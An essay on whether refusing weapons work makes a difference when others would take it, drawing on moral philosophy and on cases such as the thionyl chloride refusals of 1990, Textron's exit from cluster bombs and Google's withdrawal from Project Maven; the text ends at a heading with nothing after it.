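During the war, the British philosopher Bernard Williams invented a chemist with the same problem. George, the chemist in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), has a new doctorate, poor health, small children and no work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory researching chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The colleague replies that the research will continue without him, and that if he refuses, the job will go to a chemist without scruples who would pursue it more zealously.

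Under utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever produces the best overall outcome, George should take the job because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objected that utilitarians reach this answer too easily. On their theory, George is as responsible for what the other chemist would do as for what he does himself, and his deepest convictions are just one more preference to be weighed. Williams thought this left out integrity, by which he meant the connection between a person's actions and the commitments that make up his life. He did not think that integrity always outweighs the consequences. In a companion example, a traveller, Jim, can save nineteen prisoners by shooting a twentieth, and Williams thought that Jim should probably shoot.

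Jonathan Glover, another British philosopher, was more sympathetic to reasoning from outcomes. In *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), he asked when that excuse works. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village of a hundred people, each with a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. The first week, each bandit eats one villager's lunch and plainly harms someone. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. No villager can notice the loss of a single bean, so each bandit claims to have harmed nobody, yet the whole village goes hungry again. Glover concluded that people should count tiny harms as fractions of the total instead of treating them as zero.

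That defeats the excuse that one's own share is too small to matter, but not the excuse that somebody else would have taken the same share. If one bandit stays at home and a hundred-and-first takes his place, the villagers lose just as many beans.

### The argument step by step

The replaceability argument, as a chemist or a company might use it, runs as follows:

1. If I refuse this work, someone else will do it.
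2. The other person will do it as well, as quickly and as harmfully as I would.
3. My refusal will have no other good effects, such as persuading others to refuse.
4. Doing the work is wrong only if it leads to a worse outcome than refusing would.
5. Therefore it is not wrong for me to do the work.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true.

When a supplier leaves a competitive market, others often replace part of what it supplied. The price rises a little, which leads other suppliers to produce more and buyers to buy less. In standard supply-and-demand reasoning, the share of the withdrawn supply that is lost is D / (D + S), where D measures how strongly buyers cut back when the price rises and S measures how strongly other suppliers expand. If the two are equal, half is lost. If buyers respond only a tenth as strongly as suppliers, the loss is about 9 per cent. A defence ministry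 at war hardly reduces its orders when prices rise, so D is close to zero and the claim that someone else would do the work is nearly true. The claim is less reliable when few suppliers are capable of the work.

The same question arises in choosing a career. *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014), by William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped to found the careers charity 80,000 Hours, defends taking a lucrative job, even in a morally controversial industry, and giving away much of the pay. It argues that most of the harm would happen anyway, but the next person in the job would probably not donate the money. A year later his colleague Benjamin Todd wrote that 80,000 Hours had put too much weight on replaceability. An employer that finds another good applicant may hire an extra person, and anyone who is displaced will do something else, which also counts. In 2017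 MacAskill and Todd advised against taking a seriously harmful job in almost all cases, even to do good with the salary.

Whoever takes a job that someone else has refused may not do the same work. An employer usually offers a job to the best candidate it can find, so the next choice is likely to be slower, less able or more expensive. This hardly mattered for Dow's ten-person mixing line, but it could matter a great deal when only a few people understand a new technology. George's case shows that the replacement can also be more willing. A reluctant chemist might slow the research down, and a reluctant supplier might insist on limits that its successor would drop, as may have happened when Microsoft's refusal pushed the Israeli defence ministry towards Amazon and Google. But this defence of taking the job works only if George stays reluctant. Laboratories promote people who get results,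 and after ten years of work on nerve gas he may come to approve of it.

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the American atomic bomb project at the end of 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its own attempt. The bomb was ready the following summer. In *Leaving the Bomb Project* (1985), Rotblat recalled that he had agreed not to tell his colleagues why he was going, so his departure could hardly have persuaded any of them to follow. He then campaigned against nuclear weapons for decades and shared the Nobel Peace Prize in 1995. The evidence that his refusal made him credible as a campaigner is much stronger than the evidence that it changed any country's arsenal.

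Refusals can also add up. Suppose a project will collapse if a hundred of its engineers resign. One engineer's resignation matters only if exactly ninety-nine others resign, which is unlikely, but then it stops the whole project. Shelly Kagan, in *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011), argued that the small chance and the large effect can balance, so that each act's expected effect is close to the average effect per act. Mark Budolfson (2019) replied that real supply chains have slack, and that a person often has good reason to think the threshold is far off. His objection is strong in defence, where a ministry can hold stocks, pay overtime and recruit abroad before it gives anything up.

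**Does only the outcome matter?** In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described two people who shoot a third at the same moment, when either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shooter made the outcome worse, so on the fourth premise neither did wrong. Parfit thought this absurd and proposed that people should also ask what they do together. Christopher Kutz reached a similar position in *Complicity* (2000), using the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that no crew's bombs made a noticeable difference, but Kutz held every crew accountable for intentionally taking part in burning the city.

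Glover was wary of this line of thought. He discussed the Russian novelist Alexander Solzhenitsyn's remark that lies might even rule the world, "but not through me", and worried that people who follow such a rule whatever the consequences care more about their own clean hands than about the victims. The worry is fair when refusing makes things worse, as George's refusal would, but has much less force when refusing makes no difference to the victims.

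The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. It would excuse a hired killer who knew that a rival was ready to take the job. But rejecting it shows only that a person can have a good reason to refuse. It gives no reason to expect that refusing will deprive an army of anything, and people who refuse on grounds of complicity should not claim that it will.

### Arms exports

Governments use the same argument to defend arms sales. In November 2018, after Saudi agents had murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi, President Trump declined to cancel arms sales to Saudi Arabia, saying that Russia and China would take the business. But Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer at the Brookings Institution, had already pointed out that the Saudi air force flew American and British aircraft and could not keep them in service without American and British support. A new supplier would have had to replace the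 aircraft, the weapons and much of the training, which takes many years.

When Britain refused new arms orders from South Africa, the orders moved to France, but a later joint refusal left South Africa with worse aircraft and a larger arms industry of its own. The UN Security Council called for a voluntary arms embargo in 1963, and Britain stopped taking new orders the next year. France sold South Africa fighters, helicopters and submarines. The Security Council made the embargo compulsory in 1977, and France then cancelled the delivery of two submarines and two corvettes. South Africa turned to smuggling, covert help from Israel and its own state arms company, which built good artillery but no modern fighter. By the late 1980s, South Africa's old French jets were struggling against the newer Soviet aircraft that Cuban pilots flew over Angola.

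Broader studies point in the same direction, although they more often measure embargoes by groups of states than refusals by a single state. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Arms Embargoes* (Brzoska, 2008) examined 74 embargoes between 1990 and 2005. It found that they changed what the target imported more often than they changed its policy, and that embargoes joined by many states worked better. *Stopping the Legal Flow of Weapons* (Erickson, 2013) found that states that commit to an embargo do, on average, restrict their exports to the target. This undermines the assumption that every state cheats, but sales from elsewhere could still rise as the participating states' legal exports fall.

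A state that makes only part of a weapon can sometimes do more by refusing to supply it than a state that sells the whole weapon. Germany halted arms exports to Saudi Arabia after Khashoggi's murder, and for about five years it opposed a British sale of more Typhoon fighters, which Britain could not easily build without German parts. Germany dropped its objection in January 2024. The refusal delayed an expansion of Saudi Arabia's air force, but the country kept flying the Typhoons it already had.

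### A small chance of a long delay

Suppose an engineer believes that refusing to work on a new weapon has a 95 per cent chance of changing nothing and a 5 per cent chance of delaying the weapon by a year. If the weapon would kill 1,000 people a year once in service, the expected effect of refusing is 0.95 × 0 + 0.05 × 1,000, or 50 fewer deaths. Refusing will almost certainly make no difference, but that is a poor reason for taking the job. An engineer who can find other work gives up very little to prevent an expected 50 deaths.

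The result changes if the replacement might be keener. Let there be a 10 per cent chance that the next engineer finishes the weapon six months early, and reduce the chance of no change to 85 per cent:

| Result of refusing | Chance | Change in deaths | Chance × change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 85% | 0 | 0 |
| The weapon arrives a year late | 5% | 1,000 fewer | 50 fewer |
| The weapon arrives six months early | 10% | 500 more | 50 more |
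| Expected total | 100% | | 0 |

The benefit has disappeared. If the chance of a keener replacement were 15 per cent, refusing would lead to 25 more deaths on average. This calculation puts numbers on George's situation, and its result depends heavily on probabilities that the engineer can only guess.

The calculation assumes that a year's delay prevents a year's deaths. That is reasonable if a war will end, or a treaty will ban the weapon, on a date that does not depend on when the weapon arrives. If the army will use the weapon for ten years no matter when it arrives, the delay only postpones the deaths. The calculation also leaves out anyone the weapon would save, and Doan had letters from soldiers who believed napalm had saved their lives. It leaves out complicity too, so an engineer who shares Williams's or Kutz's view could refuse even when the expected total is zero.

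## 1969–2025: few suppliers, and states that stopped buying

The army easily replaced Dow as its napalm supplier because seventeen American companies made the main ingredient. Twenty years later it needed thionyl chloride, an industrial chemical that only two American companies made in quantity. The army wanted the chemical for only a matter of months, and both companies refused to sell it throughout that time. Other weapons went out of production in the United States because the government had stopped buying them. In one case, the last manufacturer stopped production nine years after the government stopped buying.

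### The army's search for thionyl chloride

The United States resumed making chemical weapons in 1987 after an 18-year halt. The new weapon was a binary artillery shell, which carried two chemicals in separate steel canisters. The canisters burst when the gun fired, and the chemicals mixed in flight to form sarin, a nerve agent. The army stored one canister well away from the shell, which made an accident or theft less dangerous. It planned to replace about a fifth of its old chemical stockpile with binary weapons and destroy the rest, according to UNIDIR's *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (2023), a guide that the UN's disarmament research institute wrote in 1990.

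The army filled canisters at its own arsenal in Pine Bluff, Arkansas, and assembled shells at a government plant in Louisiana. Owning the plants protected the army if an operator left, as in the nuclear weapons programme, but the plants still needed raw materials from private companies. One was thionyl chloride, which manufacturers used in pesticides and plastics and the army needed to make one of the shell's two chemicals. *Pentagon May Force Gas Sales* (1990), an Associated Press report in the Roanoke Times, reported that the army had drawn on a stock from the 1950s until 1990.

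In September 1989 the Pentagon tried to order 160,000 pounds from Mobay, a Pittsburgh subsidiary of the German chemical company Bayer. This was about three days' output for Mobay, which could make 18 million pounds a year. Mobay refused, and so did Occidental Chemical of Dallas, a subsidiary of the oil company Occidental Petroleum. Newsweek's *A Chemical Reaction* (1990) reported that the army's own stock ran out in January 1990 and production at Pine Bluff stopped.

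Mobay's spokesman, Gerd Wilcke, said the company's policy against such sales was about a year and a half old, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Firms Balk at Selling Nerve Gas Element to U.S* (1990), which puts its start in the autumn of 1988, a year before the army's order. Occidental's spokesman said his company would not sell chemicals that contributed to the proliferation of chemical weapons or to illicit drug manufacture. He would not say when the policy began, or whether it came from the chairman, Armand Hammer, a longtime advocate of better relations with the Soviet Union. Wilcke told TIME it was unethical to get involved in things that could end up in chemical weapons, and neither company gave legal liability as a reason.

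Occidental's wording suggests that the rule it applied to its own country's army was written with smugglers and foreign governments in mind. Mobay may also have been thinking of its parent, Bayer. German investigators were looking into whether Bayer had sold Iran equipment that could help make chemical weapons. Both companies refused to supply the chemical for one use but kept selling it to everyone else.

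### Two producers, or a few more

Defense officials told the Los Angeles Times that no other American company produced thionyl chloride commercially. Newsweek said only that no other American company made it in such quantity, so there may have been smaller producers. Bob Hall, a Pentagon spokesman, said that other companies might be sources, but he would not name them or say whether they could deliver.

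Foreign companies could certainly have supplied the army with thionyl chloride, a nerve-gas ingredient. The US government had recently pressed a German firm and an Indian firm to abandon a sale of 257 tons of it to Iran, more than three times what the army wanted. But the Commerce Department had just barred American companies from selling the ingredients of chemical weapons to Iran, Iraq, Syria and Libya, and the government was urging other industrial countries to adopt similar controls. Buying the chemical abroad during that campaign would have been awkward.

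It could also have used the Defense Production Act to place a compulsory order. Mobay and Occidental would have struggled to resist one, since they made the chemical, sold it to other customers and had plenty of capacity. On 27 March 1990 the Pentagon confirmed that it was considering this. The Commerce Department, which enforces the act, had not yet told the companies to sell, and White House officials were arguing about what to do. One of them favoured an order because the companies would then "get the message that this is important". Nearly a month later, Newsweek reported that the Pentagon was still considering compulsion.

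The government probably never issued an order. The army was still having difficulty getting thionyl chloride in September, which would be strange if two large producers had been legally required to supply it. The Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* reports that during the 2026 dispute with Anthropic, an expert named Dodge told reporters the government had never used the act to make a company produce something the company considered unsafe. That is only indirect evidence about 1990, when the objection was to chemical weapons and thionyl chloride itself was an ordinary industrial product.

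An order would have been lawful but embarrassing, because President George H. W. Bush had called for worldwide chemical disarmament at the United Nations the previous autumn. Dante Fascell, who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the United States was promoting "non-production, nonproliferation and nonuse" while preparing to produce chemical weapons.

### Whether the refusal stopped the shell

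The Pentagon had until 2 June to find the chemical or risk losing that year's $47 million for the shell. On 1 June Bush and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed an agreement to stop making chemical weapons and destroy most of their stockpiles.

By then Pine Bluff had been without thionyl chloride for about five months. GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1990), a report by Congress's audit office, describes two sources of delay besides the companies. Marquardt of California, which made the canisters, was supposed to finish the 1988 batch by August 1990. At the end of that month it had delivered between 40 and 78 per cent of each type of part, and GAO did not expect it to finish before January 1991. The army had also meant to complete a new chemical plant at Pine Bluff in October 1989, but construction ran until the end of August 1990, with acceptance tests to follow in October.

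GAO advised Congress in October 1989 to withhold the $47 million because of the canisters and the unfinished plant, five months before the companies' refusal made the news. The army would therefore have been late even with enough thionyl chloride. The refusal threatened more than a delay, because the army could not run the new plant without the chemical. The Los Angeles Times' *Cheney Prepares to Halt All Chemical Weapons Output* still described the shell as in production in July 1990, probably because work on the metal parts and canisters had continued.

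The agreement ended the army's need for the shell before it created any legal duty to stop production. Under Article III of the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet* (1990), the production ban would begin only when the agreement entered into force, which the Pentagon did not expect until early 1991. But in July 1990 Defense Secretary Dick Cheney withdrew requests for $74.3 million for the shell and $66.7 million for the Bigeye, a binary bomb with a long record of technical trouble, and told the military to prepare to mothball the production lines. GAO (1991) reported that the two governments had fallen behind in carrying out the agreement because they could not settle the inspection procedures. The agreement never entered into force, but the United States did not resume making the shell. The U.S. Department of War's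 *DoW Recovered Chemical Warfare Material (RCWM) Program*, an official chronology, dates the end of the binary programmes to 1990.

The companies did little to bring about the agreement. Bush had proposed deep cuts in September 1989, and in December he reportedly offered to give up production under a future treaty if the Soviet Union accepted the cuts, according to UNIDIR. The dispute over thionyl chloride became public three months later and made the programme harder to defend in Congress, where support was already weak. A Senate aide told the Los Angeles Times that Congress would almost certainly have cancelled the programmes if the Pentagon had not.

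If the Cold War had continued and the army had still wanted its shells, it could have compelled the two companies to supply it, found a discreet foreign seller or built a small plant of its own. Compelling the companies would have taken weeks, and building a plant perhaps a year or two. A long dispute would have been risky for the government, because the Defense Production Act lapsed that October. On the evidence, two companies with almost the whole domestic market could delay a weapon the government wanted, but probably could not have blocked it for long.

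### A model of what one departure costs

Napalm and thionyl chloride had different outcomes largely because they had different numbers of suppliers. A simple procurement model, meant only as an illustration, gives a rough idea of how much this can matter.

Suppose *N* companies can make a part that a ministry needs. Their costs are independent and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, where 1 is the most the ministry will pay. The ministry buys from the company with the lowest cost and pays it the second-lowest cost, because that company can charge up to that amount before the next one undercuts it. The *N* costs divide the range from 0 to 1 into *N* + 1 gaps, which are equal on average. The lowest cost therefore averages 1/(*N* + 1), and the price averages 2/(*N* + 1).

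Now one company leaves, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. With *N* − 1 companies remaining, the expected price is 2/*N*, an increase of 1/*N*. If there were only two companies at first, the remaining company has no competitor and charges the maximum of 1, which fits the same formula.

The calculation for quality is similar. If each product's quality score is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the best of *N* companies' products scores *N*/(*N* + 1) on average. If the company that makes it leaves, the ministry has to take the second best, which averages (*N* − 1)/(*N* + 1). The loss is again 1/*N* of the original quality.

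| Suppliers at the start | Expected price before and after a random supplier leaves | Rise in price | Expected best quality before and after the best supplier leaves | Fall in quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.11, then 0.12 | 6% | 0.94, then 0.89 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.18, then 0.20 | 10% | 0.91, then 0.82 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.50, then 0.67 | 33% | 0.75, then 0.50 | 33% |
| 2 | 0.67, then 1.00 | 50% | 0.67, then 0.33 | 50% |

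The effect of losing a supplier is less even than the averages suggest. With ten suppliers, the price changes only if one of the two cheapest leaves. This happens two times in ten, and the expected price then rises by half. Quality works in a similar way. If a random company leaves instead of the best one, expected quality falls by only 1/*N*², which is 1 per cent with ten suppliers and 11 per cent with three. The effect of a company's refusal on a ministry therefore depends on where the company ranks among its rivals as well as how many it has.

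The model treats each departure as a separate event, but Mobay and Occidental both refused to sell, together and for much the same reason. Their refusal left no domestic seller of any size, a situation for which the model gives no price. Price was hardly the issue, since Congress had appropriated $224.2 million for the shells over five years. The army could have paid several times the market rate for three days of Mobay's output with little effect on that budget.

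Other omissions make the model overstate how long a withdrawal would last. High prices attract new companies, and a ministry can pay for a new factory, draw on its stocks, buy abroad or compel the company that left to resume supply. A large buyer also audits its suppliers' costs and bargains, so a lone supplier may not be able to charge the maximum. But the model assumes that the ministry can switch suppliers immediately and at no cost, which is seldom true of weapons or of software installed on secret networks. Its estimates are probably too high for a long peace and too low for the first months of a war.

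### Textron leaves a market the Pentagon had already left

Cluster munitions are bombs, shells or rockets that scatter smaller explosives over a wide area. Some of these submunitions don't explode when they land, then kill civilians months or years later. A 2008 treaty bans most cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and Israel have not joined it.

By 2016 Textron, a Rhode Island aerospace firm, was the only American company still making cluster bombs. Its CBU-105 was an aircraft bomb whose submunitions used sensors to find vehicles. On 30 August 2016 Textron told financial regulators that it was ending production. A spokesman blamed reduced orders and said the weapon was reliable and met American policy, according to ARY News' *Last US cluster-bomb maker to stop production* (2016). Textron added in the filing that foreign sales needed approval from the administration and Congress,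 and that "the current political environment" made approval difficult, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Last US cluster bomb maker ending production*.

That environment had changed in May, when the government suspended transfers of the bomb to Saudi Arabia. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International had found that the Saudi-led coalition was using it in Yemen. The Dutch peace organisation PAX had also spent years asking Textron and another company, Orbital ATK, to stop making cluster bombs, according to *Last remaining U.S. producers declare having ended cluster bomb production*, a page from Stop Explosive Investments, a campaign to end investment in such weapons. Textron gave no ethical reason for leaving, so the campaigners probably influenced it indirectly, by making officials less willing to approve sales.

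Textron's exit had almost no effect on the American armed forces, because they had already stopped buying cluster munitions. The Pentagon last budgeted for new ones in 2007, and after that American production served only foreign orders, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States*, a country profile by a research project that tracks these weapons. Those orders kept the production line open for another nine years. When the US government blocked sales to some of the foreign customers, the line closed and Textron cut jobs.

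The United States still had the weapons. In 2004 the Pentagon had told Congress that it held about 5.5 million cluster munitions containing some 728 million submunitions. A 2008 policy required American forces to give up, by the end of 2018, any type that left more than 1 per cent of its submunitions unexploded. The government said that only Textron's bomb met this standard. According to the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the Pentagon dropped the deadline on 30 November 2017, fifteen months after Textron's announcement.

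Textron was not to blame for that. The Pentagon still had the company's bombs in store, and its main difficulty was the huge number of older artillery shells for which it had no replacement. But the United States ended up without a production line for its most reliable cluster munition, while keeping the less reliable ones. In July 2023, the month it destroyed the last of its declared chemical weapons, it promised old cluster shells to Ukraine, which was running short of ordinary artillery ammunition. A durable weapon can remain usable for decades after its last supplier withdraws, which is much less true of a cloud service.

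The air force has meanwhile been replacing its old cluster bombs with bombs that spray metal fragments from a single warhead and leave no submunitions behind, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *CBU-105 SFW*. It wanted to hit targets spread over an area, and more than one technology could do this.

The army went back to buying cluster munitions. Press reports say that in September 2025 the Pentagon signed a contract worth about $210 million with Tomer, an Israeli state-owned arms company, for a new type of 155-millimetre cluster shell. If the reported date is right, the contract came nine years after Textron's announcement and eighteen years after the last American budget for new cluster munitions. American forces had cluster munitions in store throughout, so the gap was in manufacturing and buying. Tomer did not strictly take over Textron's work, since an artillery shell does a different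 job from an aircraft bomb that searches for tanks.

The United States could buy a new shell from this supplier without first rebuilding an industry because another government had kept one going. The supplier also has no private shareholders, so campaigners who ask investors to sell their shares can do little about it.

**Landmine parts.** The record on landmines is similar but harder to interpret. *Exposing the Source* (Human Rights Watch, 1997) identified 47 American companies that had helped make antipersonnel mines, many by supplying components. Seventeen, including Motorola, promised to take no further part. Most of the others, including some of the largest contractors, made no such promise. The United States then produced no antipersonnel mines for at least two decades, but it already had millions in storage and was placing no new orders. It is therefore unknown whether the other thirty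 companies could have replaced the seventeen, though the model above suggests that they could.

### Biological weapons after 1969

On 25 November 1969 President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its biological research to defence. The army had researched the weapons in its own laboratories at Fort Detrick in Maryland and made them at Pine Bluff Arsenal, and no supplier had refused to make them. Nixon's advisers doubted that the weapons would be reliable in battle or add much to the nuclear deterrent. They also worried that an American programme would show poorer countries how to get a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

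The army destroyed its biological weapons by 1973, and part of Fort Detrick became a cancer research centre. In about four years, the state gave up a capability that no company could have ended by withdrawing. It kept some of the knowledge because people who design vaccines and detectors need to understand what they are defending against.

In 1972 the Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons, which had no inspection system, and then expanded its programme. Soviet leaders set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that came to employ tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 an anthrax outbreak in the city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The next year the United States alleged that an accident at a biological weapons site had caused it, while the Soviet Union blamed infected black-market meat. In 1990 the UN Institute for Disarmament Research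 (UNIDIR) could only set out both accounts.

The American account was right. President Boris Yeltsin of Russia acknowledged in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. In a 1994 study in *Science*, the biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues plotted where the victims had been on 2 April 1979. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from a military facility, a pattern that bad meat would not explain.

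Nixon's decision ended American demand but did not reduce Soviet demand. The Soviet programme had its own scientists, factories and budget, and it bought nothing that an American withdrawal could have cut off. Former Soviet scientists have said that their superiors suspected the American renunciation was a trick, so it may even have encouraged the Soviet programme. The renunciation did make the 1972 treaty possible, and it probably deterred some countries from starting their own programmes, though we can't know how many. The United States gave up little of military value, since it still had its nuclear weapons.

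Trade links states' demand for weapons. Foreign orders kept Textron's production line open after the Pentagon stopped buying, and when the Pentagon later wanted to buy again, it could buy from Israeli producers. A government that stops buying a weapon can therefore often get it again if other countries still make it. A company's refusal can in one respect go further than a government's, because Mobay's rule applied to every army that might have wanted nerve gas, while Nixon's decision applied only to the US military.

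Bush and Gorbachev tried to end demand on both sides at once. Their agreement provided for inspectors at each other's chemical weapons plants, which made it better designed than the 1972 treaty, but it still depended on both governments wanting to stop. When the leaders signed, Soviet chemists were secretly developing a new family of nerve agents, later called Novichok. In 2018 one of these agents poisoned a former Russian spy and his daughter in the English city of Salisbury and later killed a local woman. Britain held the Russian state responsible, but Russia denied involvement.

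## 2017–2025: Google leaves Project Maven and others take the work

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to run AI software on video from its drones, which were recording far more than its analysts could watch. Google supplied some of the software, then left after a staff protest. Other companies continued the work, and by 2026 American forces were using a much larger version of the system in the war on Iran. Maven was at least two products: a set of models that recognise objects in pictures, and a digital map on which officers pick targets. Google's departure affected them differently, though press accounts often describe Maven as one product that passed from Google to Palantir, a data-analysis company.

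### Finding objects in drone video

An object-detection model learns from pictures in which people have drawn boxes around things and labelled them, for example as "person" or "truck". When it receives a new picture, it draws its own boxes and gives each a label and a confidence score. Video is a rapid series of still pictures, so the software does this many times a second.

Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Maven, needed a demonstration to get the project approved. A colleague paid a San Francisco start-up $120,000 to train a model on unclassified drone video, and the model put a white dot on the screen whenever a particular object appeared. The demonstration impressed Robert Work, the deputy defense secretary, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of *Project Maven* (2026), a history by the Bloomberg reporter Katrina Manson.

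The first version of Maven's software went to special forces in Somalia in 2017, who soon disconnected it. Manson explained to Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the model judged each frame separately, so its boxes flickered on and off, and that it marked so many things that the analysts found it distracting. Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' work to help them adjust the software. During a live raid, it marked a person hiding in the bushes whom none of the analysts had seen.

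Even so, more than half of its detections were wrong. The software can still be useful if an analyst needs only a second to dismiss a false alarm, but the figure doesn't show how many people and vehicles it missed. The team also struggled to say whether the software was better or worse than a human, because nobody had measured how well humans did the job. Manson told The Wire China that the training data was also poor. Old drone footage was unusable, and the service members who volunteered to label new footage did so inconsistently, with some so frustrated that they scrawled expletives on the pictures.

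Google said it was mostly providing open-source software that the Pentagon was free to use anyway, according to SiliconANGLE (2018). The software was TensorFlow, a toolkit for building machine-learning models. Kate Conger, who covered the story for Gizmodo, told WNYC Studios that this defence was "a little bit of a red herring", since Google had accepted millions of dollars and given technical support. Manson's account supports her, as it describes how Google produced detection algorithms that American forces used in Afghanistan.

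Cukor also hoped Google would build a "Google Earth for war", a map showing what the algorithms had found and its coordinates, but Google never built it. He tried and failed to recruit DeepMind and Google Brain, the company's two best-known AI research groups, and ended up with its cloud division, which was looking for customers.

### A $9 million contract and a staff protest

Google won the Project Maven work in September 2017 through ECS Federal, a Virginia contractor, on an 18-month contract. When staff found out, executives described it as a $9 million deal. According to internal emails reported by The Intercept, the deal was worth $15 million and the company expected the work to grow to $250 million a year, about 40 times the annual value of a $9 million contract over 18 months. Executives also saw Maven as a way to sell more cloud services to the government.

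Gizmodo and The Intercept revealed Google's Project Maven contract in March 2018. Several thousand employees signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", nearly a dozen resigned, and more than 700 academics signed a separate letter. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told her staff that the contract would end in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune (2018). A few days later Google published its AI principles, in which it pledged not to develop AI for weapons, or for surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

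Google withdrew from only one contract. It declined to renew the contract but worked on it for another nine months, and it kept seeking other military business. In early 2019 Kent Walker, its senior vice-president for global affairs, wrote that an unnamed technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud service. According to an email that The Intercept obtained, Google's internal ethics reviewers had approved the new supplier, and Google had worked closely with the Pentagon on the transition. Like DuPont when it left the Hanford plutonium plant, Google gave plenty of notice and did nothing to stop its successor.

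### Who took over which part

After Google left Project Maven, a small start-up called Xnor.ai maintained the algorithms from Google's contract for the Pentagon. Xnor.ai fits Walker's description of the new supplier, though he did not name the company. Apple bought Xnor.ai in early 2020, for about $200 million according to GeekWire, and declined to discuss the purchase. The Information reported at the time that Apple had ended Xnor.ai's work on Maven, so the algorithms had lost two suppliers in less than a year.

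By then the Pentagon had other suppliers. Microsoft had a $30 million subcontract from 2019 for software to analyse drone video and wide-area aerial images. Amazon had a $20 million subcontract from 2020 for models to detect and classify objects in ordinary and infrared video. ITPro's *Amazon, Microsoft won $50m in military contracts after Google's Project Maven exit* notes that neither subcontract mentions Maven. Jack Poulson, a former Google researcher who found them in public records, linked them to Maven because other subcontracts under the same ECS Federal deals mention it. Manson's later reporting supports that link.

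These companies were ready because they had wanted the work from the start. Amazon, Microsoft and IBM had all competed for it, PBS News Hour reported in 2018. The Pentagon did not need a new main contractor, because ECS Federal had held that role since September 2017, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Experts Needed to Lead ‘Project Maven’ Move Within DOD*. ECS Federal had at least 23 subcontractors on one of its Maven contracts, according to Poulson's *Data Fusion, “Publicly Available Information”, and Project Maven* (2022). Many of them did quite different jobs from Google's, so the number overstates how many could have replaced it.

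After Google decided to leave, Cukor flew to see Palantir and asked it to build the map display he had wanted from Google. Palantir was reluctant at first, because it wanted to analyse data and had little interest in designing an attractive screen. It then spent six months developing a pilot in competition with other organisations, and this pilot became the Maven Smart System. Some people accused Cukor of favouring Palantir. He denies this, and as Manson understands it, nobody upheld the complaints.

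| Part of Maven | While Google was involved | After March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Main contractor | ECS Federal | ECS Federal |
| Image-recognition models | Google and smaller firms | Xnor.ai until early 2020, Microsoft from 2019, Amazon from 2020 |
| Map and targeting display | Planned, with Google as Cukor's first choice | Palantir, which began work in 2018 |

The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) treated Maven's image-recognition models and its map as one product. It relied on an anonymous source who had told Business Insider that Palantir was building AI to analyse drone video. Palantir may have done some of that work, but Manson attributes the models mainly to Amazon and Microsoft. Other firms displaced Google in the ordinary sense only on the models, because Palantir's map replaced a plan that Google had never carried out.

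### What the withdrawal changed

Google's departure probably set the models back by a few months at most. The Pentagon had nine months to prepare, Google's algorithms stayed in use until early 2020, and Microsoft had started work before then. Development may have slowed while Xnor.ai's engineers learned to maintain another company's software. The effect on the map is harder to judge. An enthusiastic team at Google might have built it sooner than Palantir did, but Cukor had failed to get such a team even before the protests. Kraus calls the episode a major setback for Maven. That may be fair as a description of the project's politics, but no public schedule shows how much time it lost.

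Maven's models later failed badly in new places, for reasons that had little to do with Google. Models that worked in the desert fell to 30 per cent accuracy or lower in the Philippines, where the background was mostly green. In Ukraine they could not recognise objects in snow or tell a working tank from one that had lost its turret. Microsoft and Amazon retrained them on new satellite images, and their accuracy began to recover. Google's models would also have needed new images, though its researchers might have adapted them faster.

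**Cost.** The three Maven contracts with ECS Federal paid out about $449 million, according to figures in *$142 million AI drone warfare contract from 'Project Maven' was silently erased* (Poulson, 2024). This sum is not comparable with Google's $9 million because it covered many companies and a much wider range of work, including text analysis and facial recognition. Microsoft and Amazon received $50 million between them for work more like Google's. Google had expected $250 million a year, so these figures do not suggest that its departure raised the price.

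Palantir gained the most. Manson writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that the company's business with the Pentagon had been shrinking, and that it was on its way out of the department when it won its first Maven contract. One member of the Maven team told her that the project "brought Palantir back to life". The Google employees who protested had wanted less AI in war, but one result was that a company with a divided workforce was replaced by one whose chief executive, Alex Karp, champions military work. This is close to what George's colleague predicts in Bernard Williams's example, that a more zealous chemist will take the job if George refuses it.

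The public also learned less about Maven afterwards. Soon after Google's involvement became public, the Pentagon exempted the project from freedom-of-information requests. In 2024 Poulson found that the government had deleted all record of one of the ECS Federal contracts, worth $142 million, from its public spending databases. A Pentagon spokesperson later cited a national security exemption. The protest may have encouraged this secrecy, although officials would have had reasons to hide a targeting system anyway. The secrecy made it harder for employees at the later suppliers to discover what they were working on.

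### The claim about Kabul

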